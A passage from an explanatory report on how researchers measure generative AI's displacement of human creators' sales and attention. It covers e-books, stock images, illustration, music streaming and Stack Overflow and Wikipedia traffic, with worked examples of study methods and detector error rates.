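To check that ratings reflect sales, Reimers and Waldfogel used commercial estimates of e-book sales from 2017 to 2022. About seven months after release, the correlation between the logarithms of sales and ratings was 0.6. Their January draft gives the relationship as:

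ln(sales) = 3.448 + 0.667 × ln(ratings)

By this formula, a book with 10 ratings has sold about 146 copies and one with 100 ratings about 680. Sales rise more slowly than ratings, so 61 percent fewer ratings corresponds to about 47 percent fewer sales. But the formula comes almost entirely from books released before ChatGPT, and readers of AI books may leave ratings more often or less often than readers of other books.

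Newer books have also had less time to collect ratings. To adjust for this, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release, based on how quickly books of each age were gaining ratings in early 2026. This assumes that books from 2025 will keep gaining ratings in the same pattern as older books. If a crowded market makes new books lose readers' attention sooner, the adjustment will overstate their future ratings and understate the harm.

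Amazon also publishes a sales rank for each book, and researchers have long converted ranks into sales with a formula like this one:

ln(sales) = a − b × ln(rank)

Researchers estimate a and b from books whose sales they know. Suppose a publisher's book sells 80 copies a day at rank 1,000 and 10 a day at rank 10,000. Then b is about 0.9, and the formula predicts 1.25 copies a day at rank 100,000.

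A rank only gives a book's position relative to other books, so it can fall when many new books arrive even if the book's own sales don't. Suppose 2,000 AI books overtake the novel at rank 10,000, which still sells 10 copies a day. Its rank falls to 12,000, and the old formula now predicts 8.5 copies a day. A researcher who doesn't re-estimate a and b will report a 15 percent loss that never happened. A researcher can also miss a real loss, because the ranks don't change if every book loses half its sales.

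The estimated gap also depends on how researchers treat unranked books. About 40 percent of the books in Reimers and Waldfogel's main sample had no rank in April 2026, usually because they had not sold recently. Among ranked books, those with AI had rank numbers about 35 percent higher (worse). When the researchers assumed that every unranked book sold worse than the lowest-ranked one, the gap grew to about 117 percent.

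### A displacement rate built into the model

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated that AI books raised the benefit readers get from new books by about 7 percent in 2025. Their January draft suggested that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. The later calculation uses detected AI books and compares all of a year's releases with only the human-written ones.

They used a nested logit, a version of the demand model described earlier that lets readers switch more easily from one book to another than from a book to nothing. The parameter σ sets the size of that difference. When σ is 0, another book is no closer a substitute than buying nothing, and when it is near 1, readers whose book becomes unavailable almost always choose another.

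Reimers and Waldfogel don't report a displacement rate, but their model implies one. Their results imply that AI books accounted for about 12 percent of the use of new books in 2025. If AI books had not existed, about 43 percent of their use would have gone to human-written books, and the rest would not have occurred. The 43 percent follows almost directly from σ, which Reimers and Waldfogel set at 0.443 using their earlier research on book reviews. They also tried values of 0.25 and 0.75, which imply displacement rates of about 24 and 74 percent.

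Anyone who cites the 7 percent gain as evidence that AI did little harm to authors is therefore assuming something about the size of that harm.

### Reading whole books

Ginsburg and Dhillon, with the computer scientists Tuhin Chakrabarty and Xinyue Liu, studied a narrower market with better sales data. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published romance, fantasy, crime and other genre e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily figures on their Amazon sales, prices and ranks through June 2026. (Chakrabarty is an expert for authors suing OpenAI, who agreed in October 2026 not to rely on the study, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).)

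The team ran the full text of every book through Pangram's detector, which splits each chapter into short passages, or windows, and labels each one. They grouped the books by the share of windows that the detector did not label as human-written. The table gives each group's share of the market, with sales and revenue measured around each book's release.

| AI text in the book | Titles | Sales | Revenue |
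|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A book with more than 25 percent AI text therefore earned about half as much as one with none. A different cutoff changes the size of the AI group but not the pattern. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the group accounts for 15 percent of titles and 7.1 percent of revenue.

Some books with over 25 percent AI text did much better than the average. The best-selling one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in its first year. Their share of all sales in the sample also rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

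Reimers and Waldfogel would have missed AI text that begins after the preview, for instance in a novel whose author wrote only the first chapter without AI. Their figures are also hard to compare directly with Ginsburg and Dhillon's, because Reimers and Waldfogel included nonfiction, where AI is more common, and Ginsburg and Dhillon excluded books with almost no sales activity.

Ginsburg and Dhillon's team also measured how much of the top sellers' text consisted of rare phrases shared with existing books. A phrase counted as rare if it had five or more words and appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. Among the 50 highest earners in each group, such phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in books with over 25 percent AI text and 37.7 percent in books with none. They covered 19.1 percent of the text in a set of 200 prize-winning or shortlisted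 books. Since bestsellers without AI text also share many phrases with other books, much of the overlap may come from the conventions of popular fiction. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't establish that a model copied any particular book.

### Growth that the sample builds in

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell about 54 percent, which looks like strong evidence of market dilution.

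Much of that fall would have happened without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter, but most were old by early 2026. Because books usually sell best soon after release, the average falls as old books accumulate.

Average revenue per book can fall even if no AI books enter the market and each book earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, the 100 new books earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $240,000. The number of books on sale has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, so average revenue per book has fallen from $1,000 to $262.

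In the real sample, the total number of books released by early 2026 was 38.3 times the number released in the first quarter of 2023, compared with 13 times if releases had stayed constant. But that first quarter had only about 376 books (the total of 14,419 divided by 38.3), and on average they had been on sale for only half of it.

Revenue from books released since 2023 grew 8.9-fold, but this doesn't show that AI expanded the market. The sample excludes older books, and some of the money may previously have gone to them. As new books accumulated in the sample, their combined revenue would have risen even if total spending on self-published fiction had stayed the same.

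### Comparing books at the same age

Ginsburg and Dhillon make a much better comparison. They compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025, counting each book's revenue from any advance orders and from its release date through day 90. Every book has the same amount of time to sell, so the accumulation of old titles can't affect the result.

They also looked separately at books with no AI text. This matters because low-earning AI books can lower average earnings without taking a sale from anyone. If 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each, adding 100 AI novels that earn $500 each lowers the average to $750, even if the human-written novels earn as much as before.

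Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue fell in seven of the eight genres. This is the study's most important result, because the average excludes books with AI text, so unsuccessful AI books can't have pulled it down. We would expect this decline if AI books were taking sales from human-written ones.

But this evidence doesn't show that AI caused the fall in average launch revenue. The average rose in 2024 for all three groups of books, even though AI books were becoming more common, and then fell in 2025. Either the harm began late, or something else was also affecting the market, possibly changes in readers' budgets, Amazon's recommendations or the number of competing human authors.

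The mix of authors writing without AI may also have changed. If more of the 2025 books came from beginners, average revenue would fall even if every established author earned as much as before. Authors who start using AI also leave the group. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors with less past success were more likely to use it, so their leaving should have raised the average for those who remained. In that case, the fall for comparable authors would be larger than the study suggests.

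A few hits can also move these averages a lot. Science fiction made up about 3 percent of the sample, or roughly 450 books over more than three years, so one novel earning several hundred thousand dollars could change the result for a whole year.

These problems may explain why two careful studies of the same shop reached such different conclusions. Reimers and Waldfogel projected ratings six years ahead and found them stable for human-written books of every kind. Ginsburg and Dhillon found lower revenue in the first three months for self-published fiction. AI could have hurt self-published novelists without noticeably affecting the average across cookbooks, textbooks and novels from large publishers.

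### Losing a top rank without losing a sale

Ginsburg and Dhillon also ranked the sampled books in each genre by their position on Amazon. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places where AI books made up the smallest share of releases, and about 63 percent where AI books were most common.

Some of this is arithmetic, because there are always 25 places. If books that contain AI sell as well as the others, their share of the places will be about the same as their share of all books. If they grow from 10 to 40 percent of books, the other books' share of the places must fall from about 90 to about 60 percent, even if their authors sell as many copies as before.

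A novel that moves from 25th to 26th loses its place in this measure but may not have lost any readers. Losing the place can still hurt the author if readers choose books from the rankings. To find out whether it does, researchers need to follow the sales of the books that drop out.

### One genre as the comparison group

The exception among the eight genres was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which Ginsburg and Dhillon treat as one genre. AI reached it later than the others and to a smaller extent, and launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 percent. They argue that a market-wide decline is therefore unlikely to explain the losses in the other genres.

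The contrast is evidence against a general fall in spending on self-published fiction, but it is weak evidence about what the other seven genres would have earned without AI. A low level of AI can't by itself explain why revenue from fantasy and horror rose by a third, so something else must have raised demand for them or changed which books came out. Unless the same thing was happening in crime and romance, fantasy is a poor guide to how those genres would have done without AI.

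Some of fantasy's gain may also have come from readers leaving genres full of AI books. That would exaggerate the loss, as in the earlier example of romance and historical fiction.

The sample begins in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can't be used to check whether fantasy and the other genres followed similar trends before the release. Ginsburg and Dhillon rightly call their comparisons associational.

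### How small detection errors add up

The team counts a book as having no AI text only if the detector labels every window of it as human-written. Because a novel has many windows, even a tiny error rate per window can wrongly exclude a human-written novel.

Suppose a human-written novel has 300 windows, each with an independent 0.04 percent chance of a false flag. The chance that none is flagged is 0.9996³⁰⁰, or about 89 percent, so about 11 percent of such novels would lose their "no AI text" label.

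The 0.04 percent is the average false-positive rate that Ginsburg and Dhillon cite for Pangram 3.3, the version they used. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's own description of the detector, gives rates of 0.01 percent for long-form creative writing in English and 0.49 percent for poetry. At 0.01 percent per window, only about 3 percent of the novels would lose their label.

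Neither calculation is exact. The published rates are for whole texts, and shorter passages may be harder to classify. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the detector may repeatedly flag an author with an unusual style. The same number of false flags would then fall on fewer books, so fewer would lose their label.

*Scanning for Pangram errors* tested the detector on books it was unlikely to have seen before. The blogger who ran it scanned 45 old books that seemed to have no digital edition. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 windows and flagged four, all because of text that the scanning software had invented, such as a table on a blank page. It flagged none of the books' real text. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.04 percent, which would have produced only about three false flags.

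Larger tests also show very few errors, but they don't apply the same strict rule. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents. A document counted as AI only if the detector attributed at least half of it to AI, so one wrongly flagged window in a novel would not have registered as an error. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages, but the researchers gave it at most 750 words of each page.

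False flags mostly affect the group with up to 25 percent AI text. If 11 percent of human-written books were wrongly flagged as containing AI text, they would make up about 8 of that group's 17.1 percentage points. False flags could hardly move a human-written novel into the group with over 25 percent, because about 75 of its 300 windows would have to be wrongly flagged. The finding that 20 percent of titles contain substantial AI text is therefore much more reliable than the finding that 37 percent contain any.

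A stricter standard for each flag would reduce the problem. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) also had to combine several texts in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, because each applicant wrote five essays. They flagged an applicant only if another detector, GPTZero, labelled at least one essay as AI-written with high confidence. Almost nobody who applied before ChatGPT came out met this standard. Ginsburg and Dhillon could run the same check on novels published before 2022.

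#### AI text that the detector misses

Undetected AI text is a bigger threat to the launch-revenue result. Suppose 10 percent of the 2025 books labelled "no AI text" are really AI books, and these earn half as much as the others. The group's average falls by 5 percent even if no human author has lost anything. The bias grows if newer models write text that is harder to detect.

When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Ginsburg and Dhillon used the improved version, but any study that runs a detector on books from newer models risks the same error. Detectors may also miss text from fine-tuned models. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports that GPTZero rated fine-tuned output as more human than Pangram did.

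Detectors can disagree about ordinary text too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. GPTZero disagreed about only 10 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human.

Some of these disagreements may be about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues point out that some test collections label any human text edited by a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2 percent of the words, whereas Pangram requires more editing. An author who takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself may produce a book with no AI text. The most useful definition for measuring displacement would include any book that would not have been on sale without AI, but no detector can identify those books.

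### Shared subscription pools

AI books can reduce other authors' income even when they don't take any of those authors' readers. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets members borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee. Amazon divides a monthly fund among authors according to how many pages members read, so pages read in AI books can reduce other authors' shares.

Suppose the fund is $1 million and members read 200 million pages, all by human authors. Each page earns half a cent. If members also read 50 million pages of AI books without reading any less of the human-written ones, the same fund covers 250 million pages and the rate drops to 0.4 cents a page. Human authors then receive $800,000, which is 20 percent less, even though the displacement rate is zero.

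If every AI page instead replaces a human-written one, human authors are left with 150 million of the 200 million pages. They receive $750,000, a loss of 25 percent. In general:

income of human authors = fund × human-written pages ÷ all pages

The loss is 20 percent with no displacement and 25 percent with complete displacement, whereas with ordinary sales it would range from zero to 25 percent. A low displacement rate is therefore much less reassuring for authors who depend on the fund. The loss also reaches every author in the programme. Even with no displacement, a gardening writer whose readers never open an AI novel earns 20 percent less per page.

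This depends on Amazon keeping the fund fixed. If AI books attract new subscribers and Amazon raises the fund to $1.25 million, the loss in the first case disappears.

Ginsburg and Dhillon found that AI books did relatively better in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Books with no AI text had a higher revenue share than books with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.4 percentage points smaller in those genres. This could be because the books compete for the same borrowers, or because members pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which helps any book that readers would hesitate to buy. Genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles may also differ in other ways, and the researchers don't interpret the result as a causal effect of the service.

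Their data can't show how much authors lost through the fund. The sales figures don't separate borrowing from buying, and the researchers calculated revenue by multiplying units by the consumer price, so a lower payment per page would not appear in it. Comparing genres would not reveal the loss either, because the rate per page falls for all of them at once.

### An experiment that could measure displacement

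Amazon could settle much of this by varying how visible AI books are. It would divide its shop into several hundred narrow categories, such as small-town romance or submarine thrillers. For six months, in a randomly chosen half of the categories, it would stop recommending books with substantial AI text and show them in search only to people who typed the title.

Choosing whole categories would be better than choosing individual customers, since customers see the same rankings. Before the study starts, researchers would list the human-written books and authors to follow. The list should include books from before 2023, to capture any sales that new books take from old ones.

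Suppose AI books sell 10,000 copies a week in the ordinary categories and 2,000 in the restricted ones, while human-written books sell 50,000 and 52,400. If the two sets of categories sold equally well beforehand, the displacement rate is:

(52,400 − 50,000) ÷ (10,000 − 2,000) = 2,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.3

Readers might move between categories, so Amazon should restrict a quarter of the categories in some genres and three-quarters in others. If human-written books in the unrestricted categories sell differently in the two groups of genres, readers are switching, and researchers can estimate by how much. Researchers should record pages read separately from purchases, and calculate the effect on the Kindle Unlimited fund for the whole programme.

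Six months would be too short to show whether authors give up or start writing something else. Amazon would also have to accept losing some sales, and detector errors would hide a few authors' books.

Without Amazon's help, the best substitute would be a longer sales record for the same authors, starting several years before ChatGPT's release. Researchers would also need a measure of each genre's AI exposure that doesn't depend on where people later published AI books. For example, they could ask readers to judge how well an early model wrote a chapter in each genre. They could then test whether authors who never used AI lost more income in the genres the model wrote well, and whether those genres had followed the same trend as the others before 2022.

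## Measure displacement in stock images and recorded music

The stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied requires artists to label any picture made even partly with AI, and it suspends those who lie. Researchers studying e-books instead had to use detectors to guess which ones contained AI text. The site also kept AI images out of its branded markets, which gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group.

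### What happened when the site admitted AI images

The main estimates compare the period before the site announced its new policy with the period after AI images went on sale. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised figures. The table shows both sets as changes in the ordinary markets relative to the branded ones.

| Outcome per month | 2025 paper | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
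| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists uploading non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction reports 78 percent more images and 39 percent more sales, and Waikar (2025) gives the same figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. These figures understate the increases because they treat changes in logarithms as percentages. A coefficient of 0.786 means that the number of images was multiplied by e^0.786, or 2.19, a rise of 119 percent.

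The fall in the number of artists uploading non-AI images includes both those who left and those who switched entirely to AI. Artists who switched may earn as much as before. The fall in non-AI sales also reflects both groups.

### How buyers can gain while artists lose

All images on the site cost the same. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and artists get 33 percent of the price per image. If a $30 plan covers 10 images, the artist receives about $1 for each one used.

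Suppose artists upload 1,000 images a month and sell 250 of them, which is close to the average rate in the ordinary markets before AI. If we apply the 2026 percentages, uploads rise to 2,360, of which 850 are non-AI, and sales rise to 455, of which 180 are non-AI. Buyers find 205 more images worth using, at the same price, but artists working without AI lose 70 sales.

Because the site labels AI images, we can roughly estimate a displacement rate, which comparisons between markets don't usually allow. In the example, AI images had 275 sales and non-AI images lost 70, so the rate is 70/275, or about 0.25. This calculation treats average percentage changes across many markets as if they described a single market. The rate also includes sales lost because artists made fewer pictures, not only those lost because buyers switched.

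The displacement rate depends heavily on the assumed timing of sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that every sold image had sold in its first month. They then spread sales over a longer period, based on a sample of images they had checked twice. The increase in total sales shrank from 48 percent to 13 percent, while the fall in non-AI sales hardly changed, at 34 percent. The same calculation gives a displacement rate of 0.40 under the first assumption and 0.72 under the second.

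The evidence that artists working without AI lost about three in ten sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the market grew. Sales can also rise without spending rising, because a subscriber who uses ten images instead of six may pay the same monthly fee.

The branded markets are also an imperfect comparison group. Before AI, an average of 82 percent of their new images had sold, compared with 24 percent in ordinary markets. Difference-in-differences allows the levels to differ as long as the trends are similar. But in the typical branded market every new image had sold, so the sale rate could not rise. If demand increased across the site, the two kinds of market could have responded differently even without AI.

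#### Quality and variety

Buyers benefit from more choice only if the new images are good and differ from the existing ones. To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict which images would sell, using images from before the policy change. By this measure, the 2026 revision finds that quality rose by 10 percent overall and by 2 percent among non-AI images. They infer that weaker artists left. But the remaining non-AI sales became concentrated among fewer artists, which they take as a sign that some artists with a substantial market share left too.

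The evidence on variety is less clear. The 2025 paper's introduction reports that variety rose by 28 to 35 percent, but its main regression implies an increase of only about 6 percent. Goldberg's revision adds that AI images cluster in a small part of the range of possible pictures, which may limit their value to buyers because similar pictures add less choice than varied ones.

### Niche markets

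In their 2025 paper, Goldberg and Lam divided the markets at the median size, 374 images. In the smaller markets, total uploads rose by about 163 percent and non-AI uploads fell by 13 percent, so about a third of new images were still non-AI. These results don't support the paper's description of niche markets as particularly at risk, with production shifting almost completely to AI.

Sales by artists working without AI fell by 38 percent in the larger markets and 23 percent in the smaller ones. Total sales rose by 35 percent in the larger markets and 63 percent in the smaller ones. One explanation is that AI made it cheap to supply pictures of obscure subjects with unmet demand.

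Niche artists did do worse on one measure, the share of new non-AI images that sold, which fell by 7.2 percentage points in the smaller markets and 4.2 in the larger ones. Goldberg's revision finds that non-AI artists responded to AI by moving into niches. If some of them moved into the smaller markets, that would help explain why output there held up while each image became harder to sell.

The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helped non-AI artists set their work apart. Non-AI uploads did fall less in markets for pictures of people (17 percent) than in other markets (23 percent). But non-AI sales fell by about 31 percent in both, so the rule doesn't seem to have protected artists' sales.

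### Buyers who stop using stock images

Goldberg and Lam's comparison doesn't count sales lost when buyers cancel their subscriptions and generate their own pictures. Goldberg and Lam thought this was less likely on the site they studied, because buyers go there for images with a reliable source and clear rights.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same question when two large stock-image companies, Getty Images and Shutterstock, planned to merge. According to Capital Brief's *UK competition watchdog raises concerns over Getty Images Shutterstock merger*, in October 2025 the CMA had seen no evidence that AI companies were an alternative for a significant share of demand, or would become one within a few years. The CMA mentioned buyers' worries about authenticity, quality and licensing.

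By May 2026 the CMA had changed its view and concluded that large AI companies would increasingly compete with Getty and Shutterstock, according to its *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*. Its *Final report summary* reports that a "material proportion" of customers said they were using some content generated or modified with AI. Customers can use AI pictures and still buy as many stock images as before, so these findings don't measure lost sales. But they make it more likely that Goldberg and Lam's figures leave out part of the total effect. The data in their 2025 paper also end before mid-2024, and image models have improved a lot since then.

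### Illustrators and photographers on other sites

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares about 675,000 established illustrators with 60,000 comic artists on the art-sharing site Pixiv after NovelAI launched its anime image generator in October 2022. The generator was bad at making characters look the same in every panel, as comics require. By November, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of new comics.

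Illustrators' uploads fell by about 10 percent relative to comic artists'. Bookmarks per illustration, the number of users who saved each picture to their collections, fell by 28 to 32 percent. People can view the pictures for free, so bookmarks measure attention rather than sales. Attention still matters for income because illustrators use it to sell subscriptions and win commissions.

The estimated loss of attention looks too large to come only from AI posts taking a proportional share of bookmarks. If AI posts had received as many bookmarks per post as other new illustrations, and total bookmarks had not changed, new non-AI illustrations would have lost about 22 percent. AI posts may have been unusually popular, or the estimate may be too high because some readers switched from illustrations to comics.

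Kim and colleagues found better evidence of competition by comparing fandoms. For each series or game, they divided the number of AI illustrations by the number of illustrations people had posted before the launch. Where that ratio was 0.1 higher, the estimated effect on bookmarks was about 11 percent worse. General fear of AI or protest against it wouldn't easily explain why bookmarks fell most where AI illustrations were most common. The relationship with uploads was weaker and could be due to chance.

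The change in uploads also varied widely among illustrators. Uploads fell by about 15 percent among the most productive 1 percent, but rose by 7 percent among the less productive half. They fell by 14 percent among illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites, and by 9 percent among the rest. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier studies, which found declines of 21 to 38 percent, overstated the average effect because they covered popular or productive artists. They are right about the average, but the people who post most, or sell their work, may be the ones whose losses matter most for copyright policy.

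Established creators switching to AI can't explain much of the decline on Pixiv, because fewer than 0.5 percent of them mainly posted AI work after the launch. Newcomers posted about 90 percent of the AI pictures.

The Pixiv results broadly agree with Goldberg and Lam's. On both sites, people made fewer non-AI pictures, and demand for them fell more than output did. Demand fell by around 30 percent in both studies, but the similarity is partly a coincidence because one study counts bookmarks and the other counts sales. The Pixiv data end in March 2023.

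Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research that found a larger fall in output on Unsplash, where photographers share pictures for free. Photographers whose images were in an AI training dataset uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images than comparable users whose work wasn't in it. They may have been reacting to the use of their work rather than to competition. The study measures how photographers responded, not how many sales they lost because of training.

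Surveys can cover commissions that none of these sites record. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that in spring 2026, 22 percent of about 300 Japanese visual creators told the newspaper *Nikkei* that AI had reduced their income over the past year. They most often blamed a drop in orders from companies. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of those orders would have disappeared without AI.

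All of these results concern the total effect or part of it. Goldberg and Lam think their results generally support copyright owners' claims that AI is replacing their works. The results do support the claim that AI images took sales, but they don't show that training on the disputed pictures caused those losses.

### AI music: many uploads but little listening

The French streaming service Deezer has used an AI detector since early 2025. In April 2026 it was the only service that labelled AI music and published the numbers, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026).

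Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. By October 2026 the number was almost 90,000 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks' share of listening remained small throughout. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives the same range for that share in April as Deezer reported in January and October.

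| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Most of those streams came from fraudsters, who upload tracks and use software to play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of AI tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85 percent of the current streams are also fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. It could be higher, since 85 percent is Deezer's upper figure and applies to the previous year.

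Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people may listen to more AI music on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. AI music is therefore reaching many people, but this percentage doesn't measure how much of it they listen to, because someone with one AI track among 2,000 songs counts the same as someone who plays only AI music.

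### Why the share of listening matters

Half of all uploads could be AI-made without reducing musicians' income if nobody played the AI tracks. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties pro rata, according to each artist's share of total streams. As with the Kindle Unlimited fund, AI tracks can therefore reduce human musicians' income without taking any of their listeners. If the royalty pool is fixed, AI tracks with 3 percent of paid streams take 3 percent of the pool, so researchers can estimate the loss without knowing the displacement rate.

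Suppose the pool is €100 million and all fraudulent streams are removed. If AI tracks' share of genuine listening on Deezer is at the top of the estimated range, human musicians lose about €0.5 million.

Fraudulent streams need to be counted separately because they aren't market substitution. When software plays an AI track, no listener has chosen it over a human singer's, but if the service doesn't detect the fraud, the fraudster still takes money from other musicians. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. If a service detected none of them, the share of its royalty pool going to AI tracks could be several times their share of genuine listening.

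These figures cover human musicians as a group. If people mostly use AI tracks as background music while they work, musicians who make that kind of music could lose many listeners even though the total loss is small. The AI share of streams also does not measure the effect of training.

Universal Music's statement to investors is consistent with a small loss so far. In March 2026 it said that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic, which is defending a lawsuit over song lyrics, had an obvious reason to quote the statement in its court filing, and Universal had a reason to reassure its investors. A loss could also be immaterial to a company as large as Universal and still matter to an independent musician.

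### Industry forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasts of future losses are much larger than anything in the Deezer data. They depend mainly on assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI work and how much of it will replace work they would have paid for.

CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, forecasts in *The Silent Collapse* that AI could cause losses of $232 million to $698 million a year if it displaces 5 to 15 percent of demand for stock images. Those figures imply a market of about $4.65 billion. With the $6.4 billion market that Goldberg and Lam cite for 2022, the same percentages would give $320 million to $960 million. Both ranges assume that AI will displace 5 to 15 percent of demand, so neither is evidence that it will.

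The best-known forecast for music comes from a 2024 study commissioned by CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators. The consultancy PMP Strategy carried out the study, and Deezer participated. According to Wendel's October announcement, the study found that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028, which implies total revenue of around €16 billion. Creators will not necessarily lose the revenue described as "at risk".

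For human musicians to lose 25 percent of a fixed streaming pool, AI tracks would have to account for a quarter of all paid streams. That's more than eight times the top of Deezer's current range, even with fraudulent streams included. Deezer's figures don't disprove the forecast, though, because they come from a single service that limits the spread of AI tracks. Creators can also lose work outside streaming, for example when an advertiser generates a jingle instead of commissioning one.

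## Measure lost visits to news, reference and question-and-answer sites

Unlike stock-image artists, news and reference sites mostly depend on visits, which bring in advertising revenue, new subscribers and, at sites like Wikipedia, the volunteers who write the articles. AI can reduce one of these much more than the others, so a study's findings can depend on which one it measures.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

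The earliest evidence is about contributions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow up to June 2023 with posts on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums. They expected ChatGPT to be a weaker substitute for these four sites. After ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent relative to the other sites. Two other versions of the regression estimated the fall at 11 and 14 percent. If ChatGPT also reduced posting on the comparison sites, the true loss was larger.

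*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) gives their later figure as a 25 percent fall within six months, with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Burtch, Lee and Chen also found that people took part less and asked fewer questions.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that questions with an accepted answer fell by a similar amount, 26 percent, from 212,775 to 157,187. But this is a before-and-after count, so it doesn't account for the decline that had begun before ChatGPT came out.

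A drop in posts doesn't measure the drop in visits, because most people who use a question-and-answer site read old answers and never ask anything. The value of the missing posts is also unclear. Helic and colleagues found that the remaining questions are longer and harder, which suggests that people now take mostly the easy ones to ChatGPT. Future readers lose little if the archive already answered those questions, but if a question was new, they won't find the answer a chatbot gave in private.

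### Mixed results for Wikipedia

Research on Wikipedia has found smaller or less consistent losses. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Lyu and colleagues, who measured how closely Wikipedia articles resembled text written by ChatGPT. Among popular, recently created articles, those that closely resembled ChatGPT's text lost more views after its launch than those that didn't. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. Like other comparisons of more and less exposed groups, the study can't measure the total loss.

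Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Google's AI Overviews reduced search visits to English articles by about 5 percent. Average monthly search visits per English article fell by 15.7 percent, from 4,222 before Overviews to 3,559 afterwards. Visits to the matching German articles fell by 10.8 percent over the same months, although Google had not yet made Overviews standard in Germany. English articles kept 84.3 percent of their visits and German articles 89.2 percent, so English visits fell by 5.5 percent relative to German ones (0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945). Without the German comparison, the estimated loss would be almost three times as large. The researchers estimate that the smaller loss still amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

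Other community sites may gain from AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues found that commenting in Reddit communities increased after exposure to the Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest this is because Overviews often link to Reddit, which rarely ranks near the top of the ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had less visibility to gain.

### What an AI summary does to clicks

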